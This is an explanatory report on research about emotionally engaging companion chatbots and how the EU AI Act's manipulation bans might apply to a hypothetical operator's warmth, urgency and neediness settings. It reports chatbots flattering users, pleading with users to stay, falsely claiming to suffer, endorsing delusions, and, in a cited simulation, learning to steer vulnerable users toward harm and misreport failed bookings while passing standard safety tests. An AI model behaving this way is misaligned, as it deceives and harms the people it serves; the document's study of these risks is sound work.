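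*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). One version was ordinary text chat. The other two used voice, with system prompts that made one voice professional and the other expressive and emotionally engaging.

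People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. Text and voice are hard to compare because speaking a sentence takes longer than reading one. The two voices are easier to compare, and people spent 36 seconds a day, or 11%, longer with the engaging one. That difference is small, but most people spent roughly the five minutes they had agreed to, which left little room for a larger effect to appear.

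The best evidence on retention is still commercial. Chai's reward models raised thirty-day retention by up to 30% in relative terms among people who were free to leave, but Chai did not isolate the effect of emotional tone. The academic trials isolated tone, or came close, but they are weaker evidence on retention because they paid participants to come back.

Several studies measured what people intended to do next, which is weaker evidence. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Regardless of preference, people were then randomly assigned to text with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had texted with an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had texted with a stranger.

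Most of this apparent pull towards chatbots was a preference people already had. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had wanted an AI to begin with, so five minutes with one barely changed the total. Preferences changed more among people who talked to a stranger. They found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected, and many then chose a human for next time.

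Longer use may have a different effect. In the same paper, Shi, Fang and colleagues analysed a question from the MIT and OpenAI trial about whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Over the month, preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. An operator can influence whether they do by having the character ask intimate questions.

### Errors, flattery and bad advice

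Warmth could lead people to worse decisions by making a chatbot less accurate. The 2025 warmth-training experiment was published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers asked five models the same questions from four tests before and after warmth training. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

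Warm models did worst relative to the original models in the kinds of conversation that companion apps encourage. The gap widened to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad as they asked a question, and it was 11 points when they stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, to check whether any retraining would have the same effect. The cold versions did about as well as the original models, and sometimes better.

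In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that separating the effect of warmth from the effect of the data requires also training models on the same conversations without rewriting them. They did this with three models, using a rebuilt dataset about ten times the size of the original. Training on the unrewritten conversations harmed performance at least as much as warm training. For example, a small Llama model's score on the test of common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with or without warm rewriting. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the data, long chats that look nothing like the test questions.

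This is a serious objection to the claim that warmth reduces accuracy, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the two teams used different amounts of data and scored some of the tests differently. In their reply, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also found that when they trained models on data that suited the tests, models that were warm about everything did worse on an honesty test than models that varied their tone by subject. The Llama model's honesty score, for example, fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth and to 42% with varied tone.

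There is stronger evidence that warmth makes a chatbot more agreeable than that it makes it less knowledgeable. While checking their steering vector, Kirk and colleagues measured sycophancy at settings slightly beyond those in the trial. It rose steadily from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Within the trial's range, most scores for knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed close to normal. They never retrained the language model's own weights, so the objection about unsuitable training chats doesn't easily apply to their results. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found no link between warmth and sycophancy in their test, but their models gave the flattering answer more than 90% of the time before any training, so the rate had little room to rise.

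How much a friendly character flatters users also depends on the underlying model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares agreeable and disagreeable characters on 13 open models and reports large differences between the models. An operator therefore has to test whether a warm character is sycophantic rather than assume either way.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one became less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because it mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of chatbot habits, reports that the later version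 of this research consisted of three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people.

That experiment links worse judgment with a stronger wish to come back, the combination a regulator would worry about most. But it varied flattery rather than warmth, and a chatbot can be affectionate while telling someone to apologise. The outcomes were also intentions, and they concerned people's lives, whereas consumer law often concerns a narrower decision, such as whether to keep paying for the app. Participants in the main trials here did not renew or cancel anything. The farewell experiments come closer, because staying in a chat after announcing that you're leaving is at least a decision about the product.

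*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines a different danger, in which the chatbot learns for itself which users to mislead. The researchers trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much as a company might, except that another language model played the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in.

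The chatbot learned to encourage the gullible users and give everyone else sound advice, even when gullible users made up only 2% of the total. In another setting, where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

The usual safeguards did poorly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the therapy chatbot that misled 2% of users. Williams and colleagues tried having another model remove harmful conversations before training. In a booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a failed booking had gone through, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead.

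The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. It therefore shows that ordinary feedback training can produce a chatbot that singles out vulnerable people, but not how often this happens in real products. It also shows that audits like the farewell study, which used one bland simulated user, could miss a companion that pleads only with its loneliest users.

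### Loneliness, dependence and harm

The strongest experimental evidence in favour of warm companions concerns loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) compared a session with an AI companion to other ways of spending the time. The companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, while watching YouTube videos or doing nothing did not help. In a further week-long study, loneliness fell most on the first day and stayed lower. The main explanation they found was that people felt heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot performed. A ban on warmth itself would therefore remove some of what makes the product useful. De Freitas also led the farewell audit, which documented chatbots pleading with users to stay.

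A companion chatbot's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats.

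Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood was a little better after each chat, but the same people's wellbeing was no different after four weeks. For a legal argument, the improvement in mood counts as a benefit, though none of these trials shows that it lasts.

Warmth may also help people do something they already want to do. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compares two versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. Users of the empathetic version trusted it more and tended to walk more. A manipulative operator would also want that trust, so it matters whether the trust serves the user's goal or the operator's.

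The MIT and OpenAI trial measured harm more directly, using questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences). After allowing for how long people used the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found less dependence with voice than with text, by 0.11 on a five-point scale for the engaging voice and 0.07 for the neutral one. The differences are tiny, and they count against the idea that a more emotional chatbot makes people more dependent.

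Differences in what the chatbots said may explain part of this. An automated classifier found empathetic responses in 47% of the text chatbot's messages, 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. The "engaging" voice was livelier than the text chatbot but no more empathetic, so the trial is a poor test of warmth against coldness. The engaging voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, so controlling for time leaves out any harm that the extra use may have caused.

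The most quoted finding from this trial is that heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people. But the trial didn't assign people to heavier or lighter use, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and although Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, something else in their lives could have caused both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

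Serious harm would be hard to detect in these trials for two reasons. First, participants used the chatbots little. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average person chatted for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for less than half an hour. Second, the samples were too small to detect rare events reliably. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 800 people had a sociable chatbot. If such a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand over a month, there would be a 45% chance that none of the 800 was affected. In an app with a million users, the same rate would mean a thousand people seriously harmed.

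## Usage records, surveys and reports of harm

Harm too rare for a trial to detect may still appear in the records of a company with hundreds of millions of users. Those records cover people who chose to use the product, including the heaviest users, whom the trials mostly missed. But heavy use wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between people might explain why heavy users are doing better or worse.

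### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study.

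To protect privacy, a language model labelled the conversations and no human read them. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and remarks about self-worth. If any of these gave a positive result, narrower classifiers checked for particular signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

The researchers then measured how often each sign appeared in each person's conversations for about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. Most people showed most of the signs rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Everyone in the sample was among the heaviest voice users, so the share of all ChatGPT users with such habits is probably much smaller.

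Over three months, signs of emotional engagement became less common or stayed level for most power users and became more common for a small group. This counts against the claim that the product steadily deepens everyone's attachment. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement, caused the increase in the small group.

The team also received 4,076 replies to a short survey, in which only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did had more emotional conversations, in which the chatbot also used more pet names, but the records don't show whether the user or the chatbot started it. Requests for an affectionate chatbot in users' custom instructions don't seem to explain the pattern, since the team found no meaningful difference between power users who had written such instructions and those who hadn't.

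The study gave OpenAI an early warning about heavy use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that it gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, until after reports of severe effects on some users had come in.

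In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common several kinds of trouble were across ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
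| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the attachment figure since. The figure is rough because the company accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and when cases are this rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, two thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes. The figure also covers a general assistant, and the rate in an app that sells relationships could be far higher.

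In the same post, OpenAI estimates that one update to GPT-5 led to about 80% fewer replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote those guidelines, and the clinicians who graded replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, a company that can make such a large change in one update can't easily argue that it has no control over its chatbot's manner.

### How many people have a companion

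In May 2026, YouGov surveyed American internet users for the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Of the final sample of 4,031 adults, 27% reported significant emotional or social use of AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). That category is broad, and the uses listed in the center's full report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), include amusement and personal advice as well as company when lonely.

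By contrast, an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection (cited in Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). The two figures are compatible, since many people can do something occasionally without spending much time on it.

Gallup's November 2026 study, the widest of young people, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as middling than as good or bad. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with an AI companion have human friends too. Those who used AI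 as a friend were lonelier, though Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell why. Most of the American children in a Common Sense Media survey use chatbots when stressed, lonely or anxious as well as for homework, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In a Stanford study of 1,131 Character.AI users, just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but slightly over half described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". The study also examined chats donated by 244 of these users, and more than 80% of those chats centered on emotional and social support (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026).

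### Loneliness and the direction of cause

The Stanford researchers reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. The association was strongest among those who had come for companionship. People who found their use meaningful or took pride in it tended to have higher wellbeing the more heavily they used it.

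As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness may lead to heavy use rather than result from it, or something else may cause both. For example, a person who moves to a new city may lose touch with friends and download a companion in the same month. The companion's users would then be lonelier than other people even if it was helping them. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study with the opposite pattern. Companion users in that study had higher wellbeing, especially if they were lonely, but this correlation doesn't prove a benefit either.

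Following the same people over time helps show whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Both findings could be true, but a result that depends on how loneliness is measured is a weak basis for a law, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

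In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed up with Character.AI users after about 12 months. People who were still heavily involved with their chatbots had lower wellbeing, and the researchers attribute most of this to spending less time with other people. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less of that time went with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a very small estimated effect, roughly 0.02 standard deviations. The team measured time with people only at the follow-up, together with wellbeing, so unhappy people may have stayed at home and chatted more.

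Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. People who were happier or used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return, and the team tried to correct for this statistically.

Among the 439 people in this follow-up, each standard deviation increase in the intensity of early use roughly doubled the odds of still using chatbots a year later. Having companionship as the main reason for use made no detectable difference. If attachment were the main reason people stayed on Character.AI, those who came for companionship should have stayed longer. But far fewer people named companionship as their main reason than described a relationship, so the survey question probably missed much of the attachment.

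Zhao and colleagues provided stronger causal evidence by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness and led people to see others more, and the difference in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they went back to using AI. People knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. More importantly, 84.4% used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break participants asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the chatbot. A chatbot can apparently displace human company without showing affection, and a ban on affective steering would not prevent that.

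### When a company changes the character

A sudden product change is a natural experiment because it reaches all users at about the same time, whatever is happening in their lives. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role-play, which was part of the paid subscription. Characters began to deflect advances they had responded to the week before. Users on Reddit described their companions as lobotomised, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March the company restored the old behaviour for users who had joined before February.

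OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It permanently removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says GPT-5 is less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Some of what the protesters missed was probably behavior that OpenAI had been trying to reduce.

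In both cases the chatbot still worked, but people were upset because it answered differently. This is good evidence that they had become attached to a particular character and not just to a useful service. The protests don't show how many users felt this way, since people who didn't care had no reason to post.

Grief doesn't show that anyone manipulated the users, either. People grieve for a dog, or for a café that closes, because it was good to have. A user may have become attached to a character because it listened well or because it complained whenever they left, and the grief afterwards would look much the same. If Pellam's operator turned all three settings down, an investigator could not tell from the angry posts whether warmth or neediness had kept those users. It would be more useful to know whether they had been trying to cut down their use, and whether they would have objected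 to the settings if the operator had told them about them.

Grief also reflects the pain of losing a companion, which is different from the effect of having one. Someone who is distraught in the week after an update may have been better or worse off for having the companion during the year before it.

### Case reports

The most serious allegations concern people who became delusional or killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Some families have since sued chatbot companies for wrongful death.

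A reader with the full chat log can check whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion or discouraged someone from confiding in their family, and who raised the idea first. A single log of such behavior is enough to prove that the product can behave this way. Like a published audit, it also puts the operator on notice.

Researchers can't tell from a log what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. If one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode in a given year, that would be 160,000 people among 800 million users. Many of them would leave disturbing logs while falling ill, even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Case reports can't supply a rate of harm either, because families and journalists search a person's chats after a tragedy, but hardly anyone writes a report when a chatbot persuades a user to call a friend.

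Timing could strengthen the evidence, because OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 was live for only a few days. If conversations showing signs of delusion became more common after OpenAI released it and less common after OpenAI restored the old version, the update would be the most likely cause. OpenAI's two published accounts don't include that comparison. The March emails came before the update, so it can't explain them.

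Even a proven link between a chatbot and a delusion would not prove that the operator tuned the chatbot's warmth, urgency or neediness to keep users. Agreeing with a delusion is a serious failure, but it can happen without such tuning.

### The missing data

In both the records and the trials, people become attached to chatbots and the heaviest users tend to be worse off, but neither shows that a warmer manner lowers wellbeing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later write-up of the MIT and OpenAI trial, reports no significant effects from the type of voice or topic. The trial also shares a problem with the surveys, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who signed up completed it.

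Few studies have followed adults for long. Those by Folk and Dunn and by Zhang and colleagues each lasted about a year. Zhang's team could not see Character.AI's internal changes, so they could not tell whether the company had altered its chatbots' manner during the study. Earlier studies were often much smaller. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, mentions a 12-week study of 28 new Replika users.

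Operators are in a much better position to find out. Whenever a company A/B tests its chatbot's manner, it runs a randomised trial on its users, often with far more people than any university could recruit. Chai and Meta have published engagement results from such tests but have not reported whether users were better off. Pellam's operator could have kept a few thousand randomly chosen users at the old settings for a year, then asked both groups how lonely they were, how often they saw friends and whether they were using the app more than they wanted to.

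## The EU AI Act on manipulation and emotion

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI systems only when the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so whether users end up worse off matters a great deal. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it carries the highest fines in the Act.

Two of the EU AI Act's bans are relevant to a chatbot's emotional manner. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulative methods, regardless of who is targeted, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. The Act also has rules on systems that read people's emotions, but these have little to do with chatbots that display emotions.

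The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the fullest official interpretation of the bans. It isn't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are high.

### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

The ban on harmful manipulation applies only if four conditions hold together:

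1. A company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
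4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the distortion and the distortion to the harm. Every companion app on sale in the EU meets the first condition, so a case would depend on the other three.

### Which techniques count

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. Most of the Commission's examples are images shown too briefly to notice or sounds too quiet to hear. A chatbot's visible plea doesn't fit this category well, even if the user doesn't know that the operator chose it to increase retention.

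Manipulative techniques are a better match. The Commission defines them as techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. The ban can apply even when people notice the attempt, if they can't resist it. This is relevant to the farewell hook "before you go, I want to say one more thing". In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, yet it kept users longer than any other tactic tested.

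The Commission reads the ban as also covering systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system might do so because its training data contained a lot of manipulation or because manipulative replies earned better ratings. An operator that rewards its chatbot for keeping users talking could easily end up with such a system. This reading is broader than the word "purposefully" suggests, since the word seems to require a purpose, which many operators could deny having.

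Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. OpenAI's April 2025 update was unintentionally sycophantic, and the company had not tested it for sycophancy. Whether the exception covers a case like this could depend heavily on the steps the provider took.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Pellam's character tells the user it has been thinking about them, which is false because the model does no work for that user between messages. It writes "I have something to tell you" even when it has nothing to tell. It also claims to suffer when left alone, based only on a line the operator put in the system prompt to keep people using the app.

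An operator would probably reply that users know they are talking to a machine and enjoy the pretence, as readers enjoy a novel. The Commission accepts that labelling a chatbot as AI reduces the risk of deception, but adds that deceptive techniques may sometimes still work on people who have seen the label. The comparison with a novel is persuasive for role-play the user has set up, but less so when the user has stepped out of the story to say they need to sleep.

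### Objective, effect and distortion

The first part of the third condition is met if a system has either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The objective can be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own. Without such an objective, the effect is enough, even if it has not happened yet, as long as the evidence shows that it is likely. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous amounts of exercise. Its provider wanted them to be healthy, but would still break the law if it had taken no proper precautions.

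"Materially distorting" is harder to define. The Commission borrows the idea from EU consumer law and asks whether the technique would substantially reduce the ability of an average member of the targeted group to make a free and informed decision. For highly personalised manipulation, an authority may instead consider the effect on a specific individual.

Pellam's own test is good evidence for part of this, since about 400 people stayed who would otherwise have left. But a funnier character might have kept the same people without impairing anyone's judgment, so an authority would need to know why they stayed.

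It could argue that they lacked relevant information. The Commission says an informed decision requires, among other things, information about the system's possible effects on a person's behaviour, and Pellam's operator raised the settings without telling anyone. On its own, this argument would apply too widely, since hardly any company tells customers which details of its product keep them coming back. The argument is stronger when the undisclosed detail is a false claim that the character is in pain.

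### Lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't cover what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but has to be open about what the system is for and how it works, give accurate information and leave people free to choose. Manipulation usually works covertly and benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

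Consent can keep a technique from counting as manipulative. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques, which is not manipulative if users know about them and freely agree. By the same reasoning, a user who chooses a needy character from a menu, knowing that the neediness may make it harder to leave, has a much weaker complaint than a user of Pellam. An operator could therefore lower its legal risk considerably by explaining its warmth, urgency and neediness settings and letting users turn them down.

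The purpose of the influence also matters. The Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that subliminally steers people away from smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The maker of a mental-health chatbot such as Ash could use a similar argument to defend training the chatbot to bring people back, if it could show that they get better. A companion app has no such therapeutic goal, though its maker could argue that it relieves loneliness.

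### Significant harm

The harm must be significant, and it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. A subscription of about ten dollars a month will not cause most people significant financial harm, so a case against a companion app would normally rest on psychological harm or its physical consequences.

The Commission gives two examples of companion apps, which fall on opposite sides of the line:

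- **Potentially prohibited:** An app imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions and uses emotional cues to influence its users. It makes them emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may cause significant harms such as suicidal behaviour.
- **Outside the ban:** An app has a human-like design and uses "affective computing" (technology that detects or simulates emotion) to be more appealing, and it succeeds in making users more engaged. It does not otherwise manipulate or deceive them in ways reasonably likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency.

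Both apps display emotion in ways that increase engagement, and they could look identical at launch. They differ mainly in what happens to their users, and the Commission does not indicate how much attachment is unhealthy or how many users would have to become dependent. The second example does establish that making a chatbot more human-like to raise engagement isn't enough for a breach.

To judge whether harm is significant, an authority should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. It should also consider cumulative effects. The Commission notes that psychological harm can build up over time without being obvious at first, and that short-lived effects matter more if they happen often.

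Cumulative harm is the most promising argument for a case about farewells, but the time lost is small. The most effective hook in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments kept people for about 80 extra seconds, which would add up to about eight hours if it happened every night for a year. An authority would need evidence of worse harm, such as lost sleep, neglected friends or failed attempts to quit the app.

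The exercise example suggests that serious harm to a small minority could meet the Act's harm requirement, even if any one user is unlikely to suffer it, because the Commission asks only whether "certain users" can be expected to follow the dangerous advice. But the operator is not responsible for harm from outside causes it could not reasonably foresee or control, such as events in a user's personal life. Operators will often be able to raise this defence, because lonely and depressed people are more likely to seek out a companion chatbot.

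### Vulnerable groups and loneliness

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it is easier to satisfy. The system need not use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. An authority also does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

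Loneliness is not on the list. The closest category is a "specific social or economic situation", but the Commission excludes loneliness from it because anyone can be lonely. The Commission interprets the category as covering a legal status or membership of a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty or ethnic minorities, and sometimes a temporary condition such as unemployment or heavy debt.

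The Commission's view fits the Act's examples and a narrow reading of the bans better than the opposite reading does, and an operator could reasonably rely on it. The opposite reading still has some merit. The Act says "social or economic", and a widower who lives alone and speaks to nobody for days is in a social situation that makes him easier to exploit. Anyone can become lonely, but anyone can also lose a job, and temporary unemployment may count.

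Many lonely people qualify on grounds other than loneliness. Someone with long-term depression may have a disability in the Act's sense, and age covers both the young and the old. The Commission mentions that the isolation many older people experience can make manipulation more effective. Exploiting loneliness itself may also fall under Article 5(1)(a), but the authority would then have to prove the use of a prohibited technique.

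Children get the strongest protection. One of the Commission's examples comes close to describing affective steering. The system simulates human-like emotional responses to children, fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they engage, which may lead to anxiety, dependency and poorer social development. The Commission distinguishes such designs from legitimate efforts to engage young users that respect their autonomy and safety. Where harm to vulnerable groups is uncertain, it recommends a precautionary approach, which could make up for some of the gaps in the evidence.

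Article 5(1)(b) would be hard to use against Pellam as it stands, because the operator sells to adults and the character treats everyone alike. That would change if the character became needier with people who mentioned a disability, or if the operator learned that many children were using the app and did nothing. Simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained on user feedback could learn to single out susceptible people without being told to.

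### Pellam's three settings

The table gives the likely result for each setting under Article 5(1)(a), on the evidence so far.

| Setting | Prohibited technique? | Material distortion? | Significant harm? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Mostly no, though some of the claims are false | Weak case | No measurable effect on average | Lawful |
| Urgency | Yes, and deceptive if there is nothing to tell | Plausible, but brief | Slight unless it accumulates | Probably lawful |
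| Neediness | Yes, because it makes false claims of suffering | Plausible for attached users | Plausible for a minority | Uncertain |

Warmth is the safest of the three to tune because customers often want affection. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial found no effect on average wellbeing. It did find attachment, which would matter if it later turned into serious dependence.

Of the three traits, urgency interferes most directly with a decision, because the user has just said they are leaving. An urgent message falls outside the Act's prohibition because it does too little harm, not because of the technique it uses. A law with a lower threshold of harm could prohibit the same message.

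Of the three traits, neediness is closest to the Commission's example of a companion chatbot that might be prohibited. In the brief farewell experiments, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but someone who has confided in a character for a year might well feel responsible for its suffering. No trial has tested this, so an authority would have to rely on expert opinion, users' accounts and the operator's records.

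The Commission expects an authority to consider how techniques work in combination, and Pellam's operator raised warmth, urgency and neediness at once. Warmth that creates an attachment makes neediness more effective, so a setting that is lawful alone could still contribute to a breach.

### Proving a case

Legal scholar Joshua Krook doubts that the ban can do much about chatbots. In *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), Krook argues that intent and harm are too hard to prove, particularly when a chatbot gradually worsens someone's mental health over months of conversation.

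Article 5(1)(a) of the Act refers to the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so an authority that can prove the effect doesn't need to show that the company intended it. The Commission says that intent is sufficient but not necessary, and that a company can use a manipulative technique without intending any harm.

A company whose chatbot became clingy through training could still argue in court that the legislature would not have written "purposefully" if accidental manipulation were enough. The Commission's broader reading is sensible for machines that learn, but the Court of Justice is free to reject it. The company might also have broken the rule on deceptive techniques, to which "purposefully" need not apply.

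Krook's point about harm is stronger. An authority only has to show that harm is reasonably likely, but it must do so objectively and in line with scientific knowledge. Neither the trials nor the case reports meet that standard yet. Authorities can demand information from companies and inspect their premises, so they would quickly find Pellam's system prompt and test results. They would find nothing about wellbeing, because the operator never asked about it.

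That creates a bad incentive, since a company that measures how its users are doing may produce evidence against itself. The Commission partly addresses this by considering whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took measures to prevent it. An authority may also consider a system's opacity when judging whether it caused the harm. An operator that has read the published audits and chosen not to investigate further is in a worse position than one that investigated and made changes.

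### Providers and deployers

Article 5 applies to providers when they place a system on the market or put it into service, and to deployers when they use it. Pellam's operator is both provider and deployer, so it can't shift the blame from one role to the other.

When the provider and deployer are different companies, each is responsible for what it controls. The Commission expects a provider to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation and to forbid prohibited uses in its terms. A deployer must not bypass those safeguards. If a shop instructed a previously non-manipulative chatbot to beg customers not to leave, the shop would be responsible for that behaviour. The provider might also be responsible if it had made no reasonable effort to prevent such use.

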